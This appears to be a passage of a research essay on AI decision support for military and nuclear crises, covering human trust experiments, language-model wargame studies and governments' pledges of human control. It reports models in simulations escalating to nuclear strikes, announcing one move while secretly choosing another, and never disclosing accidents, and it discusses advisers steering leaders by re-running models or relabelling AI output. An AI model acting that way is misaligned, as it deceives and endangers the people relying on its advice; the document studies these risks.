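Identifying an aircraft on a screen has no consequences, so soldiers may behave differently when they have to approve an attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real military targeting system. According to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

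In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. On the project page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team had asked whether decision-makers would instead defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

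The study shows that the source of a recommendation can change a decision. An adviser could exploit this framing effect by presenting an AI system's output as an officer's judgment. The study is weaker evidence that people are mistaken to approve fewer strikes when the recommendation comes from an AI system. That could be a mistake if the system's intelligence were at least as reliable as the officers', but even then, extra hesitation might be justified before a strike that could kill many civilians.

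Distrust of AI also protects decision-makers only if they know that AI was involved. The Israeli participants knew it was, but a president might not, because an aide who shortens an intelligence summary can cut the words "according to the targeting system" as easily as the level of confidence.

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations of an AI's output can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs push users to check the output for themselves. In cyber security, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts significantly influenced analysts, and could produce either over-reliance or lasting scepticism. Interface designers therefore have some control over how readily people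 accept an AI's output.

A smaller Australian experiment found that labels imitating image-recognition software, whether correct or incorrect, had no detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainees to play a gunner protecting soldiers on patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed it only after they had positively identified hostile intent. The labels appeared on some of the clips.

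The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted what they saw, which is plausible because the supposed gun was visible on the screen. Leaders can rarely see the evidence for themselves. A president cannot see whether a forest hides missile launchers, for example, so advice from software could influence a president far more than it influenced the trainee gunners.

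Real staffs also work at a different pace. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. Someone who studies one replica target carefully may study the fiftieth target of the day less closely. According to early reports from Gaza, Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system within seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think that account was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had already helped determine which names officers would review when they chose that level.

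### When AI takes charge

Christopher Whyte, who studies national security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, has tested how people behave in a crisis when AI has different amounts of authority. For *Bolts from the blue*, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the school. Participants faced a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with AI that could make decisions itself.

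When the AI was in charge across several areas, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much more as people traditionally do in a crisis. Whyte attributes the hesitation to simultaneous uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. He concludes that familiarity with the technology would not remove the hesitation.

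Whyte found a similar pattern in another study, although the AI in that study was used by the attacker and did not advise participants. Almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government's interference in an election. The VCU Wilder School describes three versions of the threat: human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, and a campaign run by a "strategic" AI program. People facing the AI-run campaign doubted their training, hesitated and were more likely to ask for intelligence. Experience and education helped moderate reactions to the AI-assisted hackers but did not affect reactions to the AI-run campaign.

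A small group reacted in the opposite way. They believed that AI would eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general, and they took risks and acted against their training. Whyte (2025), a research note on decision-makers from across the United States, also reports wariness and an unwillingness to be assertive. An average could hide a few reckless people among many cautious ones, and in a crisis, one reckless person in a senior post could matter a great deal.

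Requests for more intelligence are especially relevant to the options leaders see, because someone who makes one has realised that the briefing may be incomplete. Whyte's participants asked more questions when AI had the authority to decide, which is not how armed forces mostly use it today. When AI only assisted them, they behaved much as usual. They may have remained as alert as ever, or the software may have seemed too ordinary to question. His simulations do not show which, because extra requests indicate caution but not whether anyone asked for the right thing.

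CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that varying the level of AI capability in crisis simulations had no observable effect on strategy. Players still tended to combine several instruments of power. This is some evidence against the idea that AI quickly changes how people think about a crisis. But experienced officials already know they can use diplomacy and economic pressure. AI may matter more for options they are less likely to know about, such as an air raid that becomes possible if four tankers move from another region.

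### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers are closer to presidents than cadets are, and some later brief presidents as generals and admirals. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He published the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which each participant rates several descriptions whose features vary at random. Comparing many ratings lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters on its own.

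The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features of the technology varied, including its purpose, its precision, how independently it operated and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Change in trust |
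|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, and neither did whether China and Russia also had it. The officers were fairly consistent, giving matching answers 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

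Nobody in this experiment received advice from AI or had to decide anything. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions because these officers connect battlefield operations to strategy, and he thinks they probably apply similar standards at every level. That may be true, but his scenario described a weapon or tool used in a war, which the officers could judge by the number of people it killed. A program that drafts options for a president does not kill people directly, so it is harder to judge that way. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt the comparison could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. He also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

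Officers trusted AI more when it was precise, killed few civilians and contributed to victory. The survey presented these as facts, but leaders in a crisis would have only forecasts, which might come from the same advisers or software that proposed the option. Leaders could then trust an option partly because its source predicted good results, a problem that also arises with human planners.

The small preference for AI in intelligence gathering is also a concern because sorting intelligence comes at the start of the decision process, where an unopened image or a wrong label can remove an option before anyone has thought of it. People watch closely for errors in a strike because it is visible and controversial, while sorting intelligence looks harmless. If officers relax most at that stage, they will have fewer chances to notice that an option is missing.

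### Accepting an answer and noticing a missing option

Most of these experiments measured how people respond to something in front of them.

| Study | What the AI did | What the researchers measured | Could they detect a missing option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Recommended one of two identifications | Whether people changed their answer | No |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Recommended a target | Whether people approved the strike | No |
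| Dobos and colleagues | Labelled what was on the screen | Whether people fired | No |
| VCU Wilder School on Whyte's simulations | Supported or made decisions | Hesitation, uncertainty and requests for intelligence | Only indirectly |
| Lushenko | Nothing, since it appeared only in a description | Stated trust | No |

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the danger these experiments leave out. In Talbert's example, an AI system highlights one building on a screen full of possible targets when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. Talbert argues that such systems can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any alternatives. He offers no experiment to support this, but the mechanism is clear enough to test.

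People need different information to catch the two kinds of error. A cadet who doubts a wrong identification can look at the aircraft again, because the evidence is on the screen. But a list of three strikes doesn't show that a fourth option was possible. To notice that it is missing, a leader has to imagine it, remember it or ask what the planners discarded.

Suppose software prepares 100 briefings. In ten, it recommends a poor option but lists a better one lower down. In another ten, it omits the best option. A reader who followed bad advice 8 per cent of the time, like the cadets, would correct about nine of the ten poor recommendations. But that reader could not recover the ten missing options by comparing the listed ones, however carefully, so better training against automation bias would help only with the poor recommendations.

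Algorithm aversion would not solve the problem either. A president who distrusts the software's top-ranked option and picks the second is still choosing from its list. Rejecting the whole list would help only if someone else could supply another, and that person might rely on the same data. Overruling the software might even make the president feel more independent, although both options came from its list.

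In the agenda-setter model, the leader has no automation bias and judges the proposal correctly, yet the adviser can still get twice the force the leader wanted. Even if an experiment proved that leaders never accept a bad answer from AI, the adviser would still have power over the decision by choosing the options.

Studies without AI suggest that people often fail to add options missing from the list they are given. In Weiner's nuclear survey, more people declined to launch when the list mentioned that choice. Declining is an unusually easy option to think of, and a technical alternative that depends on an aircraft's range or the location of its fuel would be much harder to think of.

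Psychologists study a related failure called choice blindness, in which people do not notice that someone has secretly changed an option they chose. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026) examines this failure in military decisions. It is relevant to software that rewrites a plan between an officer's approval and the final briefing. The officer has seen the original plan and can compare it with the new one, but a leader cannot make that comparison if an adviser removed an option before the leader saw it.

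Omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, are closer to the problem. For example, a radar operator may miss an aircraft that the software did not mark. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Even a test of omission errors would not fully settle the matter, because an operator knows what an aircraft looks like, which makes an unmarked aircraft easier to look for than an unmentioned policy.

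Researchers could directly test whether officers notice a missing option by giving them a crisis file with the facts needed to work out a good option, and a list of options that leaves it out. They would tell some officers that AI had prepared the list and others that a human staff had. Half of each group would also see a note giving the number of options the planners had rejected and the reasons. The researchers would then count how many officers proposed the missing option or asked a question that would reveal it.

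If 30 per cent of people noticed the omission on a human staff's list and 20 per cent on an AI system's list, such a study would need about 290 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than all the cadets in the West Point experiment. A control group should write down its own options before seeing any list. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether the list had narrowed people's thinking or whether they would have missed the option anyway.

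## Language models choosing options in simulated crises

If leaders seldom notice that an option is missing, it matters a lot how the list is made. A language model that drafts a briefing has to choose which options to include, rank them and forecast their results. If it tends to favour force or leave out compromise, the briefing may do the same without anyone intending it, and this could affect a president who never sees the model. Researchers have begun to look for such tendencies by testing models in simulated crises. In most of these experiments the model plays a national leader, and none of the evidence comes from a working headquarters.

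Much of this research builds on a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes in detail. In each simulation, a single model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each country's moves from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful moves were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear moves were rare. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

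### Payne's nuclear game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

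The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak. Beta has a much larger army and a cunning, unpredictable premier. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, announced a planned action and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time.

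The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only verbal descriptions, but each action had a hidden number:

| Type of action | Options | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, a symbolic gesture |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their old positions |
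| Non-nuclear pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear signalling, a test explosion, a strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, threats against cities |
| Full nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a five-point lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the move one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

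### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Accounts differ on what the study's widely reported figure of 95 per cent measures. The title of the university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), refers to signalling, but Payne says in the text that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". In *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, Tom's Hardware reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

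Payne's paper reports that in 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they were considering them. In 20 of the 21, at least one side also reached 450, the lowest step at which a weapon hits a target. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. Payne also writes that reaching 450 was less common than signalling, which is true when counting players rather than games. By his percentages for each model, 41 of the 42 players signalled and 32 reached 450.

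However, some of those 20 games may not have involved the use of nuclear weapons. Payne counts every step from 450 upwards as use, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities. He appears to report three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in three different games and no weapon followed, nuclear weapons were used in only 17 of the 21. The count also seems to include accidents, because his figures for full nuclear war include them. The models still used nuclear weapons in most of the games, but 95 per cent is the upper limit.

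### Deadlines and differences between models

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The results below leave out wins against a copy of the same model:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | Never |
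| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | Twice, by accident |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but its more forceful moves mostly went further than it had announced. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and in one game it chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn.

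GPT-5.2 changed the most, with a typical peak of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. In one game, the side holding more territory on turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and ordered a nuclear strike. In another game, it chose several tactical strikes that it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into full nuclear war. If a planner copied that description into a briefing, it would make a nuclear campaign sound modest.

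The deadlines may not explain all of this. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. Some scenarios gave the model strong reasons to use nuclear weapons, including one whose text said that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The mineral contest is a better test because national survival was not at stake, and GPT-5.2 still turned to nuclear weapons in both of its games. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when there was no deadline, but he gives no counts.

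If deadlines do make some models more aggressive, this could happen just when people rely on the software most. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects military planners to have stronger incentives to use AI when they have very little time.

A planning tool would also forecast how an enemy might respond to each option. Payne's models predicted responses fairly well in open-ended games but made serious errors near deadlines, because they relied on the opponent's past behavior. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. A leader who received Claude's forecast would have underestimated the risk of standing firm.

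### Why no model gave ground

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their old positions, which accounted for 45 moves, or about 7 per cent. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so.

Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game gave a player trying to win little reason to concede. A concession could only widen the gap in the opponent's favour, and the published scoring gave no credit for a peaceful settlement or for lives saved. The models could also see from earlier turns which moves had gained territory. Several scenarios included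 warnings that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges.

A blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, fairly objects that the prompts made nuclear strikes seem justified, that 21 games are too few and that no people played the same game. Without human players, the study can't show that models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne concedes that the number of games is small. In response to the concern that his Cold War setting steered the models, he points out that the three behaved very differently with the same material. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons after a more neutral briefing.

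League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with a less structured game. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear after League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

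League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they can't say whether Payne's models escalated because of their goals or because of the fixed list. In their own game, though, the change that preceded nuclear use was the new goal. They offer the goal as an alternative to the explanation given by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence theory than about de-escalation. If League and Dawson are right, an officer's instruction to "resolve the dispute on our terms" at the top of a request could affect the options more than the choice of model does.

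### The same briefings as students

Payne had no human players, but Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, were able to compare models with people. Groups of graduate students at American universities had played four simulations, about the Middle East, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from lists of three to six. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and lists, and counted how often each model picked the students' action:

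| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each list had three to six options, so random picks would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

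The low agreement between models and students in the second round may reflect missing information, although Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people adapt differently as a crisis develops. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. According to the prompt in the appendix, the models had to answer for both rounds at once, so they made their second choices without those results.

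The instructors who wrote the lists of actions rated each one's severity on a six-level scale from low to extreme. The severity of the chosen actions rose between rounds for the students and for every model. It rose most sharply for Mistral and least for Qwen, with the students in between. On this measure, the models were not generally more reckless than the students, but the students were not officials and the simulation was not about nuclear war.

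The models' explanations sounded calmer than their choices. For every model, the most common argument was about stability and de-escalation. It made up about a third of the main arguments, even though the actions grew more severe. This category is broad and includes deterrence, so the explanations did not necessarily contradict the actions. But a leader who read only the explanations could easily miss that the options had become harsher.

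### Small changes to the instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the version of Rivera's game that starts without a crisis, with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each variant ten times and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
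|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the model's output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The most effective change was an instruction of fewer than 50 words that told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. With it, there were no nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten unmodified games. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent.

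Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their experiment covers one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. If staff can make a model more cautious with one sentence, they can also make it more aggressive with another, and a leader who sees only the finished options would not know which sentence they had used.

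An instruction can have this effect without mentioning war. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of runs even when the country was already certain to win. It launched in 93 per cent when also told to reason only in English, the language of the prompt, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Its reasoning mentioned moral costs and victims more often under the Japanese instruction.

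Five other models launched in most runs, and language made little difference. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 per cent of the time. But Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the winning move, and he presented it as an academic exercise partly because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to what the models would recommend in a realistic crisis.

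### Models that advise instead of play

A model that plays a leader picks one action and tries to win, while a decision-support system advises a person who can reject its advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the closest large test of models as advisers. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation question had five possible answers: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models answered every version of every question five times.

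No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The eight models included GPT-5.2, which almost always launched nuclear weapons in Touchent's game. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of the difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

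The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. This gives advisers a new way to shape a choice, by repeating a question until the model gives the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The officer can then present it as the software's advice without mentioning the other answers, though a record of every run would reveal them.

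Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" added, so that the models could reject the listed options. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. When they did, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed conditional cooperation, while the original list had only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". A planner who asks a model to rank a fixed list may never learn that the model would have suggested something in between.

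Newer models have superseded all the ones named here. By December 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2, Anthropic Claude 5, and Google Gemini 4, and none of these studies reports results for those generations. Jensen and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the versions they tested, and that a model inside a working system, with its own instructions and documents, may behave differently from the same model on its own. The effects of goals, deadlines and wording are worth testing again in new models, but the percentages will probably change.

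None of these experiments asked a model to draft a list of options for a person, the task that matters most for what a leader sees. The refusal to concede in Payne's games may not carry over to this task. A model that never withdraws as a player might still list withdrawal as an option, or it might omit it or attach a forecast so bleak that nobody would choose it. Researchers could test this by giving the same crisis file to several models and a human staff, asking each for five options with forecasts, and repeating this many times. They could then count how often each one's lists included a concession, a delay or a request for more information, and compare the forecasts for those options.

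## Pledges of human control over nuclear decisions

Some governments have promised only that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A language model could leave withdrawal off a list of nuclear options without breaking that promise, because the country's leader would still decide. Other governments, including the United States, have also promised to keep people involved in the work that informs the decision, which includes preparing the options. These pledges concern the top of the chain of advice and do not show how government staffs work.

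### The wording

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The pledge appeared in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That October, the Biden administration pledged in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the U.S. Department of Defense's statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

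Neither sentence mentions AI, but AI was the reason for the American one. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House, that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials found the idea weird, and he thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

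McGuire also rejects the common summary of the pledge as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He expects AI to help greatly with early warning, and he thinks the important thing is that "pressing the button must stay with the president". The pledge's wording allows AI in early warning, but it covers much more than the president's final order, because otherwise the word "informing" would add nothing.

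*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. A promise of human control over the final decision places no limit on such early-warning software, but one that covers informing the decision requires a person to be involved whenever dismissing a track is critical, as it would be if the track were a real missile.

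Both 2022 documents also promise leaders enough time to "consider courses of action". This promise doesn't ensure a range of choices, so a president could have a whole day to compare three nearly identical plans.

A September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action, which called human control "especially crucial" for the same actions the three allies had listed. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, but lists no endorsement by Russia, China or India.

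The United States issued two more statements that November. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), a public account of new presidential guidance, repeated the sentence from the 2022 review almost word for word. It also described how planners write nuclear plans against particular adversaries in advance (deliberate planning) and tailor options to a crisis as it develops (adaptive planning). A tool that drafts courses of action quickly would be most useful in adaptive planning, where staff would also have the least time to notice what it had left out.

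The same month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision itself, not the steps before it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the statement was much less expansive than the American pledge and that he wouldn't call it an agreement. McGuire added that Chinese officials rarely say anything about nuclear policy, which may explain why the two governments settled on so little.

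Most later statements are also narrow. India told a disarmament conference in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In July, a group of Nobel laureates and experts meeting in Rome declared that an automated system should never make the "final decision" to launch. Russia promised a "decisive role" for human judgment in its report to the 2026 treaty conference. That role could cover more than the launch order, but the report doesn't specify which tasks people must perform.

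### What remains of the American commitments

The Trump administration restated the pledge in May 2026, in its report to the treaty conference. The Arms Control Association quotes the report as saying that the United States will in all cases retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The association calls this a reaffirmation, but the new version drops the words "all actions critical to". The change could broaden the pledge, because it no longer exempts noncritical actions, but it could also weaken it, because one person anywhere in the process of informing the president might be enough.

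The status of the older documents is uncertain. The Pentagon's policy chief has ruled out a new posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, so no new review will confirm or replace the 2022 text. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning to revise the guidance described in 2024 to give more weight to limited nuclear strikes. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", which is close to what Kissinger asked for in 1969. The law requires a report to Congress before revised guidance takes effect, which may show whether the human-in-the-loop sentence remains.

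Little seems to have followed from the Biden-Xi statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, says it is unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with it. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

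Congress has enacted less than the executive branch has promised. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the US Code, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The passage covers carrying out a president's decision but not preparing the options, and it sets no penalty. The 2026 act added general rules on AI, including a steering committee and a framework for assessing models, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

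A defence bill for 2027 would turn part of the policy into a prohibition. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Her ban would affect the making of options more directly, because nuclear options differ mainly in their targets. The defence bill's future was still uncertain on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

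### Five options become three

Suppose a nuclear-armed state has fired a nuclear weapon at an American base, and an AI tool drafts five responses: wait and verify, attack with conventional weapons, or carry out a small, medium or large nuclear strike. The tool discards the first two because it forecasts that they will fail, so officers never see them. The officers carefully check the three nuclear strikes and pass them to the president, who picks the smallest.

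| Commitment | What people must control | Does the example breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No, because the president decides |
| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, if discarding the two options was critical |
| US posture review, 2022, and employment report, 2024 | The same actions, with a human in the loop | Yes, on the same condition |
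| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | The same actions | It conflicts with the principle on the same condition, but the Blueprint is not legally binding |
| US report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the decision | Unclear, because officers took part in informing the president |
| Section 1638, enacted in 2024 | Executing the decision | No, because the tool acted before the decision |

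The answer often depends on the word "critical", which none of these texts defines. A reasonable test is whether knowing about a discarded option could have changed the president's choice. If the tool had dropped two slight variations on the medium strike, the loss would hardly matter. Here it dropped every alternative to nuclear use, so I think the breach is clear. Nobody can apply this test without seeing what the tool discarded, so a government that takes the broader pledge seriously has to have someone look at those options as well as the ones it kept.

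The pledge covers actions, and approving a filter's rules in advance gives people control only over the rules. A defender of the tool could argue that people did control the filter, because an engineer and a colonel approved its rules a year earlier. But a rule might reject any conventional attack with less than a 70 per cent chance of success, and the engineer and colonel might never have imagined a case in which this left only nuclear options.

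The wording has a larger gap, because it would not cover the tool if it had drafted only the three nuclear strikes. The president would get the same list, but the tool would have discarded no options, so an officer would have no separate action to approve.

A government could also claim to have kept every pledge in the table even if an officer only glanced at all five options and approved the tool's selection in ten seconds. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the same point about targeting when she told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). NTI (2025), an American nuclear security organisation, raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient".

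Even full compliance with the pledges would not prevent agenda control, the older problem of advisers shaping a leader's options without the leader's involvement, because the pledges only limit what machines may do without people. Officers chose the targets and options in SIOP-62, so the plan would have satisfied all six commitments, yet it left Kennedy almost no choice.

### An oversight body

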